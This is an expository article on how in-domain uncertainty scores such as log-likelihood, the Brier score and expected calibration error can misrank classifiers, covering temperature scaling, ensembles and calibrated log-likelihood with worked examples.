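# Why in-domain uncertainty scores can misrepresent a model's reliability

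## What in-domain uncertainty scores are and what is inferred from them

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute a probability for every class on the list. These probabilities provide both an answer and an estimate of how uncertain that answer is. The estimate matters because people and other software act on it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a diagnostic network that passes a case to a human doctor when its confidence is low. This helps patients only if low confidence and errors tend to occur together.

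Researchers compare uncertainty estimates by scoring them, usually on test examples from the same source as the training examples. The method with the better score then becomes known for better uncertainty estimates. People can easily make this inference without noticing, but it is valid only if several assumptions hold.

### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classification network computes one real number for each class, called a logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

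$$\hat p(y=c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(z_c/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $z_c$ is the logit for class $c$, $C$ is the number of classes, and $T$ is a positive number called the temperature, which is 1 by default.

Suppose a network with three classes computes logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. At a temperature of $T=1$, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probability of cat falls to 0.51 at $T=2$ and rises to 0.87 at $T=0.5$. A very high temperature makes all classes nearly equally probable, and a temperature close to zero puts almost all the probability on one class. Cat remains the most probable class throughout, so changing the temperature does not change the network's answers. Engineers can therefore choose $T$ after training, using held-out examples. This is called temperature scaling.

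The largest of the probabilities is the classifier's confidence: 0.67 in the example at $T=1$.

Softmax probabilities always add up to one over the known classes, so the cat-dog-fox network cannot output "none of these". Given a picture of a bicycle, it still divides its probability among the three animals. An even division would bring confidence down to one third, the lowest value possible with three classes, but the softmax formula doesn't require an even division.

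### Three kinds of test data

In-domain data are test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Researchers usually collect one set of labelled examples, train on most of it and test on the rest. Methods for adjusting a model's probabilities also rely on the data sharing a distribution. Guo and colleagues, for example, assume that the training, validation and test sets all come from the same one.

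*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two main kinds of data that break this assumption. In the first, shifted data with known classes, the inputs have changed but the right answer is still one of the model's classes, as with a blurred photograph of a cat or a rotated handwritten digit. Accuracy usually drops on such inputs, and a good uncertainty estimate would show confidence dropping too. In the second, data from unknown classes, the right answer is not one of the model's classes, as when a network trained to recognise animals and vehicles receives photographs of house numbers.

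The two kinds of data need different tests. Shifted data with known classes have correct labels, so every in-domain score can be computed on them too. Data from unknown classes have no correct label among the model's options, so nobody can compute the probability the model gives to the right answer. Ovadia and colleagues instead look only at the predictions, to see whether confidence is lower than on familiar inputs.

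### Log-likelihood and the Brier score

Two scores dominate the comparison of predicted probabilities. For $n$ test examples, where example $i$ has input $x_i$ and true class $y_i$, the log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class:

$$\mathrm{LL}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \hat p(y=y_i\mid x_i)$$

The test log-likelihood is never above zero, and higher is better. Many papers report its negative, the NLL, for which lower is better. Networks commonly train on the NLL, called cross-entropy loss in that setting, so the test log-likelihood measures how well a network does its training task on new examples.

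The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\bigl(\hat p(y=c\mid x_i)-\mathbb 1[y_i=c]\bigr)^2$$

The symbol $\mathbb 1[y_i=c]$ equals 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. Three predictions show how the two scores behave:

| Image | True class | Cat | Dog | Fox | Log of the true class's probability | Squared distance |
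|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.105 | 0.015 |
| 2 | cat | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.693 | 0.380 |
| 3 | dog | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −2.303 | 1.260 |
| Average | | | | | −1.034 | 0.552 |

The first answer is right and confident, the second is right but hesitant, and the third is wrong. The wrong answer accounts for most of the penalty under either score. A model that ignored the pictures and assigned each class a probability of one third would get a log-likelihood of −1.099 and a Brier score of 0.667, so the network scores better on both measures.

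If some probability on the third image moves from dog to fox, so that dog gets 0.01 and fox 0.39, the network's answers and confidence stay the same. The Brier score worsens from 0.552 to 0.629, which is still better than ignoring the pictures, but the log-likelihood falls to −1.801, which is far worse than ignoring them. One small probability on one image has reversed the ranking under the log-likelihood but not under the Brier score. Ovadia and colleagues say that one drawback of the log-likelihood is that it can put too much weight on very small probabilities.

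Published Brier scores use different formulas. The sum above ranges from 0 to 2, as in Glenn Brier's 1950 definition, but the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) reports that half of this sum is now commonly called the Brier score. Other authors divide the sum by the number of classes, which would turn 0.552 into 0.184. These differences do not change rankings on one dataset, but readers need to check the formulas before comparing numbers from two papers.

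### What makes a scoring rule proper

Both scores are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. If $S(P,y)$ is the penalty for forecast $P$ when outcome $y$ occurs, and $Q$ is the true distribution of outcomes, then $S$ is proper when

$$\mathbb E_{Y\sim Q}\,[S(Q,Y)]\;\le\;\mathbb E_{Y\sim Q}\,[S(P,Y)]\quad\text{for every } P \text{ and } Q$$

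A scoring rule is strictly proper when only $P=Q$ minimizes the expected score. The idea came from weather forecasting. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by being dishonest.

If an event has a true probability of 0.7, a forecaster who reports 0.7 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.42, summed over both classes. Reporting 0.9 raises the expected penalty to 0.50, and reporting certainty raises it to 0.60. The logarithmic score also favours reporting 0.7, and it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who is certain and wrong. A simpler-looking rule, the linear score, rewards the forecaster with the probability given to whatever happened. Under that rule, reporting 0.7 scores 0.58 on average and reporting 1.0 scores 0.70, so ranking models by it would reward exaggerated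 confidence. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss the linear score as an example of an intuitively appealing but improper rule.

Accuracy, the share of right answers, is a proper score but not a strictly proper one. If one of two classes has a true probability of 0.7, every reported probability above 0.5 for that class leads to the same choice and the same expected accuracy. Accuracy therefore doesn't distinguish a correct report of 0.7 from an overconfident report of 0.99, which is why uncertainty scores are needed.

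Propriety is valuable, but it guarantees only that the true probabilities get the best expected score. No trained network reports the true probabilities, and propriety doesn't determine how two imperfect forecasters should be ranked. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules will rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, so collecting more test examples does not resolve the disagreement.

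The reason is easiest to see with two classes. Suppose someone acts whenever the predicted probability of an event exceeds a threshold, such as carrying an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 0.2. Each threshold defines a simple score, and, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, the forecast affects that score only through which side of the threshold it falls on. Under mild conditions, proper scores for two-class problems are weighted mixtures of these simple scores. The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight. The logarithmic score gives a threshold $q$ the weight $1/(q(1-q))$, which is 4 at $q=0.5$, about 101 at $q=0.01$, and grows without limit towards 0 and 1. The logarithmic score therefore puts great emphasis on how the model handles near-certainties. That emphasis may suit safety monitoring at a nuclear plant better than sorting a photo album, but no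 theorem determines which score to use.

A second limit is that the expectation is over a single distribution of cases. Gneiting and Raftery note that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations, and that a weather forecast with the better score for one place or season might have the worse score for another.

### Where the probabilities come from

The uncertainty estimate that takes the least compute is a single network's softmax output, used directly or after temperature scaling. It requires one training run and one pass through the network per input. Its probabilities reflect one setting of the network's weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts, although many other settings would have fitted the training data about as well.

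The other main methods average over several settings. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, write them all in one form:

$$\hat p(y\mid x)\approx\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(y\mid x,\omega_k),\qquad \omega_k\sim q(\omega)$$

Each $\omega_k$ is one setting of the weights, drawn from a distribution $q$ that differs between methods. If one setting gives cat a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3, the average is 0.6, so disagreement between the settings lowers the final confidence.

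Dropout is a standard training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, which discourages the units from depending too closely on one another. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input through the network many times with different units missing, and averages the results. Training takes no more computation than usual, but prediction takes more because of the repeated passes. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) observe in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the dropout rate controls both how strongly training restrains the network and how large the resulting uncertainty is.

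Variational inference is more explicitly Bayesian because it approximates the posterior, the probability distribution over the weights given the training data. The posterior can't be computed exactly for a large network, so variational inference uses a simpler family of distributions, typically an independent bell curve for each weight, and trains the centres and widths of those curves to match the posterior as closely as the family allows. At test time, it draws several sets of weights from the curves and averages their predictions. Storing a width as well as a centre for every weight doubles the number of learned parameters.

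A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks trained independently from different random starts. It does not require Bayesian methods. Different starts tend to lead training to quite different solutions, whereas dropout and the usual forms of variational inference stay near a single one. Training, memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of networks, so an ensemble of five, a common choice, needs five times as much of each as a single network.

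### The inference and its premises

The inference under examination runs: *method A scores better than method B on in-domain data, so A's uncertainty is more reliable.*

"Reliable" is ambiguous here, because a model can score better than another even though its stated confidence is less accurate. Suppose a test set contains two classes in equal numbers. Model B reports 0.5 for both classes on every input. Model A reports 0.99 for the class it picks, and is right 90% of the time in each class. A has the better log-likelihood, −0.47 against −0.69, and the better Brier score, 0.196 against 0.5. These better scores are justified, since B has learned nothing. But A makes ten times as many errors as its 99% confidence implies, while B's 50% is exactly right.

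The standard decomposition of the Brier score, given by Ovadia and colleagues, shows what happened. The score equals uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Uncertainty is the unpredictability of the labels, which is the same for every model on a given test set. Resolution measures how well the forecasts sort the inputs into groups with different outcomes. Reliability, despite its name, is a penalty for the mismatch between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The sum is 0.5 − 0.32 + 0.016 for A and 0.5 − 0 + 0 for B. A's resolution lowers its score far more than the penalty for overconfidence raises it.

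Outside forecasting, people usually mean more by reliability than either of these terms. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) evaluated 15 models as agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps by themselves. Borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering, they divided reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and limits on the harm a failure does. The Brier score, a calibration measure and an error-detection measure all appear only under predictability. Scores developed for image classifiers are thus still used on much newer systems, where they cover one of the four parts of reliability. The robustness measures compare success rates before and after a disturbance, but they don't test whether the model's confidence remains trustworthy afterwards.

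The case against reading too much into in-domain scores comes largely from two papers. Ashukha and colleagues studied only in-domain image classification and argued that many common scores fail to compare methods fairly even there. They recommended a corrected form of the log-likelihood rather than abandoning in-domain evaluation, and they saw a stable ordering of methods in their experiments. A year earlier, Ovadia and colleagues had argued from experiments on images, text and advertising data that evaluation is most meaningful under distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data a model meets in use and the data it was trained on. They reasoned that adjusting probabilities on held-out data works well in domain but can fail after even a mild shift, and that shifts are common in real use because, for example, the inputs to an online service change with the hour and the season.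 Their argument applies even if the flaws Ashukha and colleagues identified are fully corrected.

Put together, the objections suggest what the inference has to assume:

1. The score reflects the quality of the uncertainty. If A leads only because its temperature happens to suit the test set, or because it gets more answers right, the lead is about something else.
2. Calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy, is measured fairly for both models and captures what a user needs. Unlike the log-likelihood and the Brier score, the usual version is not a proper scoring rule.
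3. Scores for detecting errors set both models the same task. Each model makes its own mistakes, so this is less obvious than it looks.
4. The gain comes from the method. An ensemble of five networks has had five times the computation of its rival, and Gillis and Trappenberg ask for comparisons at matched computation for that reason.
5. When the members of an ensemble agree, their answer is more likely to be correct. Networks that learned from the same examples could also agree on the same mistake.
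6. The ranking holds on other data. Gillis and Trappenberg call in-domain calibration a weak predictor of behaviour under shift, though a weak predictor of calibration could still be a fair guide to which method ranks first.
7. The difference is stable and useful. It should survive a new training run or a new dataset, which is not a safe assumption when data are scarce, as Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, found for regression tasks, and it should be large enough to change somebody's decisions for the better.

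Few uses of the inference need all seven premises. A comparison by log-likelihood alone does not depend on how calibration error is measured, and a comparison of two single networks needs no assumption about agreement among ensemble members. A factory camera that photographs the same parts under the same lamps for years may come close to meeting the sixth premise. The general claim that a method "gives better uncertainty", with no data or purpose specified, relies on the most premises.

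## How temperature and overconfidence distort comparisons of log-likelihood

A model's log-likelihood depends partly on how well the model separates easy inputs from hard ones, and partly on how extreme its probabilities are overall. Temperature controls only the second part. Comparing log-likelihoods at the default temperature of 1 may therefore rank models by how well that temperature suits them. It often suits them badly, because training tends to push probabilities towards the extremes.

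### Why training on cross-entropy produces overconfidence

A classifier is overconfident when its average confidence exceeds its accuracy. Guo and colleagues showed this in 2017 with two networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. It was 16.5 percentage points for the ResNet and 4.9 for LeNet.

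Their explanation starts from the training loss, cross-entropy, which reaches zero on an example only when the network gives the true class a probability of 1. Early in training, a network lowers the loss largely by classifying more images correctly. A large network eventually classifies almost every training image correctly, and from then on it can lower the loss only by raising its confidence.

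When the cat-dog-fox network from the previous section gives cat, dog and fox logits of 2, 1 and 0 on a picture of a cat, its loss is 0.41. Doubling all three logits leaves the answer unchanged and cuts the loss to 0.14. On a training set without errors, doubling every logit always lowers the loss, and doubling again lowers it further. On new images, however, some of the network's answers are wrong. If the picture shows a dog instead, doubling the same logits raises the loss from 1.41 to 2.14.

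When Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% late in training while its test NLL got worse. They also found larger calibration errors in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They did not claim that these factors caused the overconfidence.

Engineers fit the temperature with the same cross-entropy loss that trained the network, yet the second fit can correct miscalibration left by the first. The classical explanation, which Mattei and Loureiro (2026) discuss in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, is that a network with millions of weights can overfit its training data, while a single temperature fitted on fresh data is unlikely to. They think the full explanation is more complicated, because theoretical work on logistic regression has found that calibration doesn't consistently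 improve or worsen as the number of parameters grows.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that base language models, which are trained only to predict the next piece of text using cross-entropy, are remarkably well calibrated when they answer questions briefly. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its loss on new data, and a large model could easily learn such a simple adjustment. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They assume that pretraining finds all the easy improvements, and support this assumption with partial proofs and experiments.

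The two accounts are probably compatible. The ResNet was trained on the same 45,000 images hundreds of times, so it could keep lowering its training loss after its test loss had stopped falling. A base language model is trained on much of its text only once or a few times, which makes the two losses less likely to diverge.

### Whether current models are overconfident

Training on small datasets still produces overconfidence. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) report that a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 had an accuracy of 76.8% and an ECE of 9.2 points. They also fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an open language model, on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. It answered 81.3% correctly with an ECE of 17.2 points. When they followed three models through training, the calibration error reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved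 only a little. For a ResNet-50 trained on the easier CIFAR-10, the minimum came at epoch 60 of 200 (an epoch is one pass through the training set).

Recent image classifiers with extensive pretraining can be underconfident rather than overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested three of them on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found all three underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4 points. The older Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 3.8 points, so it looked much better calibrated. Fitting a temperature to each model lowered the ECE to 1.6 points for ConvNeXt and 2.1 for the Vision Transformer, which reversed their order.

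Most language models that people use have gone through post-training, which teaches a base model to follow instructions. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-training with reinforcement learning systematically damages calibration. In *SupportCal*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 12 post-trained models on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, taking each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the answer options. The ECE ranged from roughly 20 to 50 points, and the base versions were generally better calibrated. Fitting one temperature per model reduced the average ECE to about 5 points.

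Researchers often have no access to these probabilities for the leading commercial models, so they ask the model to state its confidence instead. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four question categories, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling words from books. Gemini scored 0.367 on a version of the Brier score that uses only the chosen answer, worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

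Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found similar differences on a chart-reading quiz. Anthropic's Fable 5 got 97.1% right with an average stated confidence of 89.3%, while Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro got 84.3% right with an average of 97.8%. These are rough estimates because each model gave only 102 answers, on 34 underlying questions. Stated confidence is also generated text, and may not match the model's internal probabilities.

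Some models in a comparison need a temperature above 1 and others need one below 1. They are therefore not all overconfident to a similar degree, and their raw scores may be wrong in different ways.

### Temperature scaling step by step

To fit a temperature, the engineer needs a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that the network did not train on.

1. Run every example in the calibration set through the network once and store its logits.
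2. Find the temperature that gives the lowest NLL on those examples:

$$\hat T=\arg\min_{T>0}\;-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\exp(z_{i,y_i}/T)}{\sum_{c=1}^{C}\exp(z_{i,c}/T)}$$

3. Divide the logits by $\hat T$ for every later input before applying the softmax.

Here $m$ is the number of calibration examples and $z_{i,c}$ is the logit of class $c$ on example $i$. The search took Guo and colleagues about ten iterations and a fraction of a second. Mattei and Loureiro show that it is easy because the loss is a convex function of $1/T$, with exactly one minimum as long as the network makes at least one mistake on the calibration set.

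They also show that, at the temperature that minimizes the loss, a model's actual average loss equals its implied loss, which is the average loss it would have if its predicted probabilities were true. Model A from the previous section always has a confidence of 0.99 but is right 90% of the time. Its implied loss is 0.056 and its actual loss is 0.470, so its temperature is too low. Raising the temperature until its confidence is 0.90 makes both losses 0.325.

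Temperature scaling fails if the network makes no mistakes on the calibration set. The loss then keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, which pushes the network toward complete certainty. That would be right for a network that has learned a rule without exceptions. Mattei and Loureiro warn that, more often, the calibration set was too small to contain an error, and scaling would make overconfidence worse. A simple safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1, although this would also prevent scaling from correcting underconfident models such as ConvNeXt.

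Temperature scaling also works without the logits. Raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and dividing by the sum gives exactly the same result:

$$\hat p_T(y=c\mid x)=\frac{\hat p(y=c\mid x)^{1/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}\hat p(y=j\mid x)^{1/T}}$$

This is convenient for ensembles, because an average of several networks' probabilities has no logits of its own.

Corrections more flexible than a single temperature can overfit. Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, which recombines all the logits and needs 10,100 parameters for 100 classes. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, it raised the ECE from 16.5 to 25.5 points, while temperature scaling lowered it to 1.3. They then gave each class its own scaling factor, and the fitted factors came out nearly equal. The network's probabilities were too extreme in much the same way for every class, so one temperature could correct them.

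### How a temperature reverses a ranking

Suppose that model A has a new rival, B, which is right on 85% of inputs and always has a confidence of 0.85. B makes more mistakes, but its confidence is exactly right. Their raw scores are:

$$\mathrm{NLL}_A=-0.9\log 0.99-0.1\log 0.01\approx 0.470$$

$$\mathrm{NLL}_B=-0.85\log 0.85-0.15\log 0.15\approx 0.423$$

A lower score is better, so B leads. Almost all of A's loss comes from the tenth of inputs where it gave the true class a probability of only 0.01. The next table shows A's score at other temperatures. B's score stays at 0.423, which is already its best.

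| Temperature applied to A | A's confidence | A's NLL | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.919 | B |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.470 | B |
| 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.325 | A |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.428 | B |

A leads at any temperature between about 1.13 and 4.9. It gives the same answers in every row, so B's lead at the default temperature comes entirely from A's poor scaling. Ashukha and colleagues warn that comparing log-likelihoods at suboptimal temperatures can produce an arbitrary ranking of methods.

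The Brier score is also sensitive to temperature, but it gives less weight to very small probabilities, so A scores better even before rescaling, at 0.196 against 0.255.

### The calibrated log-likelihood and test-time cross-validation

Ashukha and colleagues propose comparing models by calibrated log-likelihood, the log-likelihood of each model at its best temperature. They treat the model and its temperature as one system. Model A's calibrated negative log-likelihood (NLL) is 0.325 and model B's is 0.423.

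Finding the best temperature requires labelled data not used in training, and many benchmarks, including CIFAR, come with only a training set and a test set. If researchers hold back part of the training set, their networks learn from fewer examples than published networks trained on all of it, which makes comparisons unfair. They could instead set aside part of the test set, but scores on the smaller remainder would be noisier.

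Ashukha and colleagues use the test set to fit the temperature, in a procedure they call test-time cross-validation. They split the test set at random into two halves, fit the temperature on one half and score the other half with it. They then swap the halves, so no example is scored with a temperature fitted on it. They repeat this for five random splits and average the results to reduce the noise.

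The procedure corrects every model with temperature scaling, which helps some models more than others. In the ImageNet experiments by Hekler and colleagues, it helped one older design, the Swin Transformer, only a little, while two corrections that are more flexible than temperature scaling worked better on all the designs. If a model gains little from temperature scaling, part of its deficit in calibrated log-likelihood may therefore be a fault that another correction could remove.

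### Two rankings that changed after rescaling

The clearest reversal in the experiments by Ashukha and colleagues involves test-time augmentation, which averages predictions over randomly altered copies of an image. They trained deep ensembles of ResNet50 networks on ImageNet. In the plain version, every network received the central part of the image, while in the augmented one, each network received its own random crop, sometimes flipped.

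Augmentation made the ensembles more accurate but lowered their raw log-likelihood. After temperature scaling, the augmented ensembles had the better log-likelihood, provided they were large enough. With ten networks, the calibrated negative log-likelihood improved from 0.805 to 0.793, but with five it worsened from 0.823 to 0.855. Ashukha and colleagues attribute the poor raw scores to the extreme random crops customary for ImageNet. Such a crop may show only a small part of the object, so averaging over crops probably makes the ensemble underconfident. A reader who saw only the raw scores would wrongly conclude that augmentation harms the uncertainty estimates of large ensembles, when it only causes a temperature error that scaling can correct.

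Their second case compares Bayesian methods with ordinary single networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The Bayesian methods had clearly better raw log-likelihoods, but temperature scaling removed much of their lead. The table gives the calibrated NLL on CIFAR-10, with ten samples for each Bayesian method. The Laplace approximation draws its samples from a bell curve around the trained weights, whose width depends on how sharply the loss rises there.

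| Network design | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | Variational inference | Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.223 | 0.224 | 0.184 | 0.201 |
| ResNet110 | 0.150 | not tested | 0.144 | 0.153 |
| ResNet164 | 0.144 | not tested | 0.146 | 0.146 |
| WideResNet | 0.125 | 0.119 | 0.127 | 0.122 |

On the last three designs, a single network with a fitted temperature does about as well as the Bayesian methods. Averaging over weights helps an overconfident network by lowering its confidence, but a fitted temperature can do the same with one pass per input instead of ten.

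Some of the lead was real, though. Variational inference and the Laplace approximation stayed ahead on VGG16. SWAG, which fits a bell curve to the weights that the network passes through late in training, beat the single network on all four designs, scoring 0.105 against 0.125 on WideResNet, for example. No single temperature could have produced these gains, so they must come from better answers or from a better separation of easy and hard inputs.

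### How much of the calibrated log-likelihood is accuracy

A weakness of the calibrated log-likelihood is that it closely tracks accuracy. Across the ensembles that Ashukha and colleagues tested, its correlation with accuracy was above 0.95, compared with above 0.86 for the raw log-likelihood. At a correlation of 0.95, a linear fit to accuracy explains about 90% of the variance in the scores, so one could have predicted most of the ranking from accuracy alone.

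The correlation rises after rescaling because differences in temperature, which have little to do with accuracy, no longer affect the score. In the comparison of A and B, nothing except accuracy is left. Each model has the same confidence on every input, so after rescaling its confidence equals its accuracy $a$, and its score is

$$\mathrm{NLL}=-a\log a-(1-a)\log(1-a)$$

A wins because it is right more often. It has no idea which of its answers are wrong, and neither does B.

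The calibrated log-likelihood also rewards a model for being less confident on the inputs it is more likely to get wrong. Suppose model C has a confidence of 0.99 on three quarters of inputs and 0.51 on the rest, and is right exactly that often in each group. Its accuracy is 87%, three points below A's, but its calibrated NLL is 0.215, far better than A's 0.325. The metric can therefore rank a less accurate model higher if that model's uncertainty is more informative.

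This also happens with real networks. With ten samples on VGG16, Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation both had an error rate of 5.82% on CIFAR-10, but their calibrated NLLs were 0.224 and 0.201. On ResNet110, a single network had an error rate of 4.69% and a calibrated NLL of 0.150. Fast geometric ensembling, which averages networks saved at intervals during extra training, had a slightly higher error rate of 4.73% but a better calibrated NLL of 0.137.

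The high correlation partly reflects which methods were compared, which ranged from single networks to ensembles of 100. Larger ensembles tend to improve both accuracy and log-likelihood. Among methods of similar accuracy, the tenth of the variance that accuracy doesn't explain can determine the ranking. Calibrated log-likelihood is therefore most informative about uncertainty when accuracies are nearly equal, and papers that use it should also report accuracy. ConvNeXt and the Vision Transformer, for example, have accuracies of 86.2% and 81.8%, so a lead in calibrated log-likelihood could easily come from accuracy alone.

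### Models that nobody rescales

The raw score still matters because many models are used without a fitted temperature, so their users get the raw probabilities. If a hospital refers every case with a confidence below 0.95 to a doctor, it will refer none of model A's cases, although A is wrong on a tenth of them. A would score well at a temperature of 2.1, but that doesn't help patients whose hospital uses the raw probabilities. Users often can't correct the problem themselves because, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues note, commercial providers often restrict access to the probabilities.

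Someone choosing between two models that will run exactly as supplied should compare their log-likelihoods without adjusting the temperature. A method that needs no adjustment has a practical advantage in this case. Ashukha and colleagues found that the default temperature tends to be better for ensembles than for single networks, though still not the best, so ensembles have some of this advantage.

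But research papers usually compare methods to determine which gives better uncertainty estimates. A difference in NLL that fitting a single temperature can remove is weak evidence that one method estimates uncertainty better. Reporting both raw and calibrated NLL would serve readers who compare methods as well as those who use a model without fitting a temperature. For model A, not fitting a temperature raises the NLL from 0.325 to 0.470.

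Rescaling has also become easier. Scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, now includes temperature scaling. Luo and colleagues fitted their temperatures without labelled answers, using the better-calibrated base models as a guide. Written confidence can be corrected too. *BAS* (2026) reports that five language models were heavily overconfident on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. A correction fitted on held-out questions cut their ECE from typically 60–90% to a few percent. All these corrections need examples that resemble the inputs the model will receive in use.

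The choice of score can change how a system should be built. Ashukha and colleagues found that milder random crops left their augmented ImageNet ensembles well calibrated without temperature scaling, while severe crops could give much better results once a temperature was fitted. Mild crops therefore suit a team that won't fit a temperature, but severe crops are worth trying if it will.

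## What calibration error measures and what it misses

The calibrated log-likelihood depends heavily on accuracy, so it is a poor guide to whether predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration error measures this directly. Its usual version, expected calibration error (ECE), is easy to compute and comes out in percentage points, which probably helps explain why so many papers rank methods by it. But a model that has learned nothing can have an ECE of zero, and a perfectly calibrated model will usually have a measured ECE above zero.

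### Calibration of one answer and of all the probabilities

A classifier is calibrated for its top class if it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8, and likewise at every other confidence $s$:

$$P\bigl(Y=\hat y(X)\mid \hat p_{\max}(X)=s\bigr)=s$$

Here $\hat y(X)$ is the class the model predicts for input $X$, $\hat p_{\max}(X)$ is its confidence, and $Y$ is the true class. Joint calibration is stricter. It requires every probability in the vector to be right, among all inputs that receive the same vector $\mathbf s$:

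$$P\bigl(Y=c\mid \hat p(X)=\mathbf s\bigr)=s_c\quad\text{for every class } c$$

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) describes a hypothetical diagnostic system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of some other condition. If half of the patients who receive these figures have the benign tumour but 30% have the aggressive cancer, the system is calibrated for its top class but understates the risk of aggressive cancer by a factor of three.

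Joint calibration would rule this out, but it is hard to measure because few patients receive the same full set of probabilities. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a compromise called classwise calibration, which checks each class separately. Of all the patients given a 10% chance of aggressive cancer, 10% should have it, whatever their other probabilities were.

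### How ECE is computed

ECE tests only the top class. Hardly any two predictions have exactly the same confidence, so the calculation sorts them into bins and compares averages:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of predictions. $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the fraction of predictions in the bin that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. The usual choice is 15 bins of equal width. The example below uses four bins and 200 predictions.

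| Confidence | Predictions | Right answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 10 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 20 | 9 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.0070 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 40 | 26 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.0120 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 130 | 117 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.0390 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.0605, or about 6 percentage points. The model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the others, and ECE counts both as errors. Almost two thirds of the total comes from the top bin because most of the predictions are there.

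### Perfectly calibrated models with a positive ECE

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and has a confidence of 0.8 on all 25 examples in a bin. It should get 20 of them right, but by chance it may get 18 or 23. The gap is then 0.08 or 0.12. ECE uses absolute gaps, so good and bad luck in different bins add up instead of cancelling. For a calibrated model with confidence $c$ and $n_m$ examples in the bin, the expected gap is approximately

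$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,c(1-c)}{\pi\, n_m}}$$

This approximation gives 0.064 for 25 examples (the exact figure is 0.063) and 0.020 for 250. Splitting 250 predictions with confidences near 0.8 into ten bins of 25 instead of one bin would therefore roughly triple the expected ECE, although the model is perfectly calibrated in both cases.

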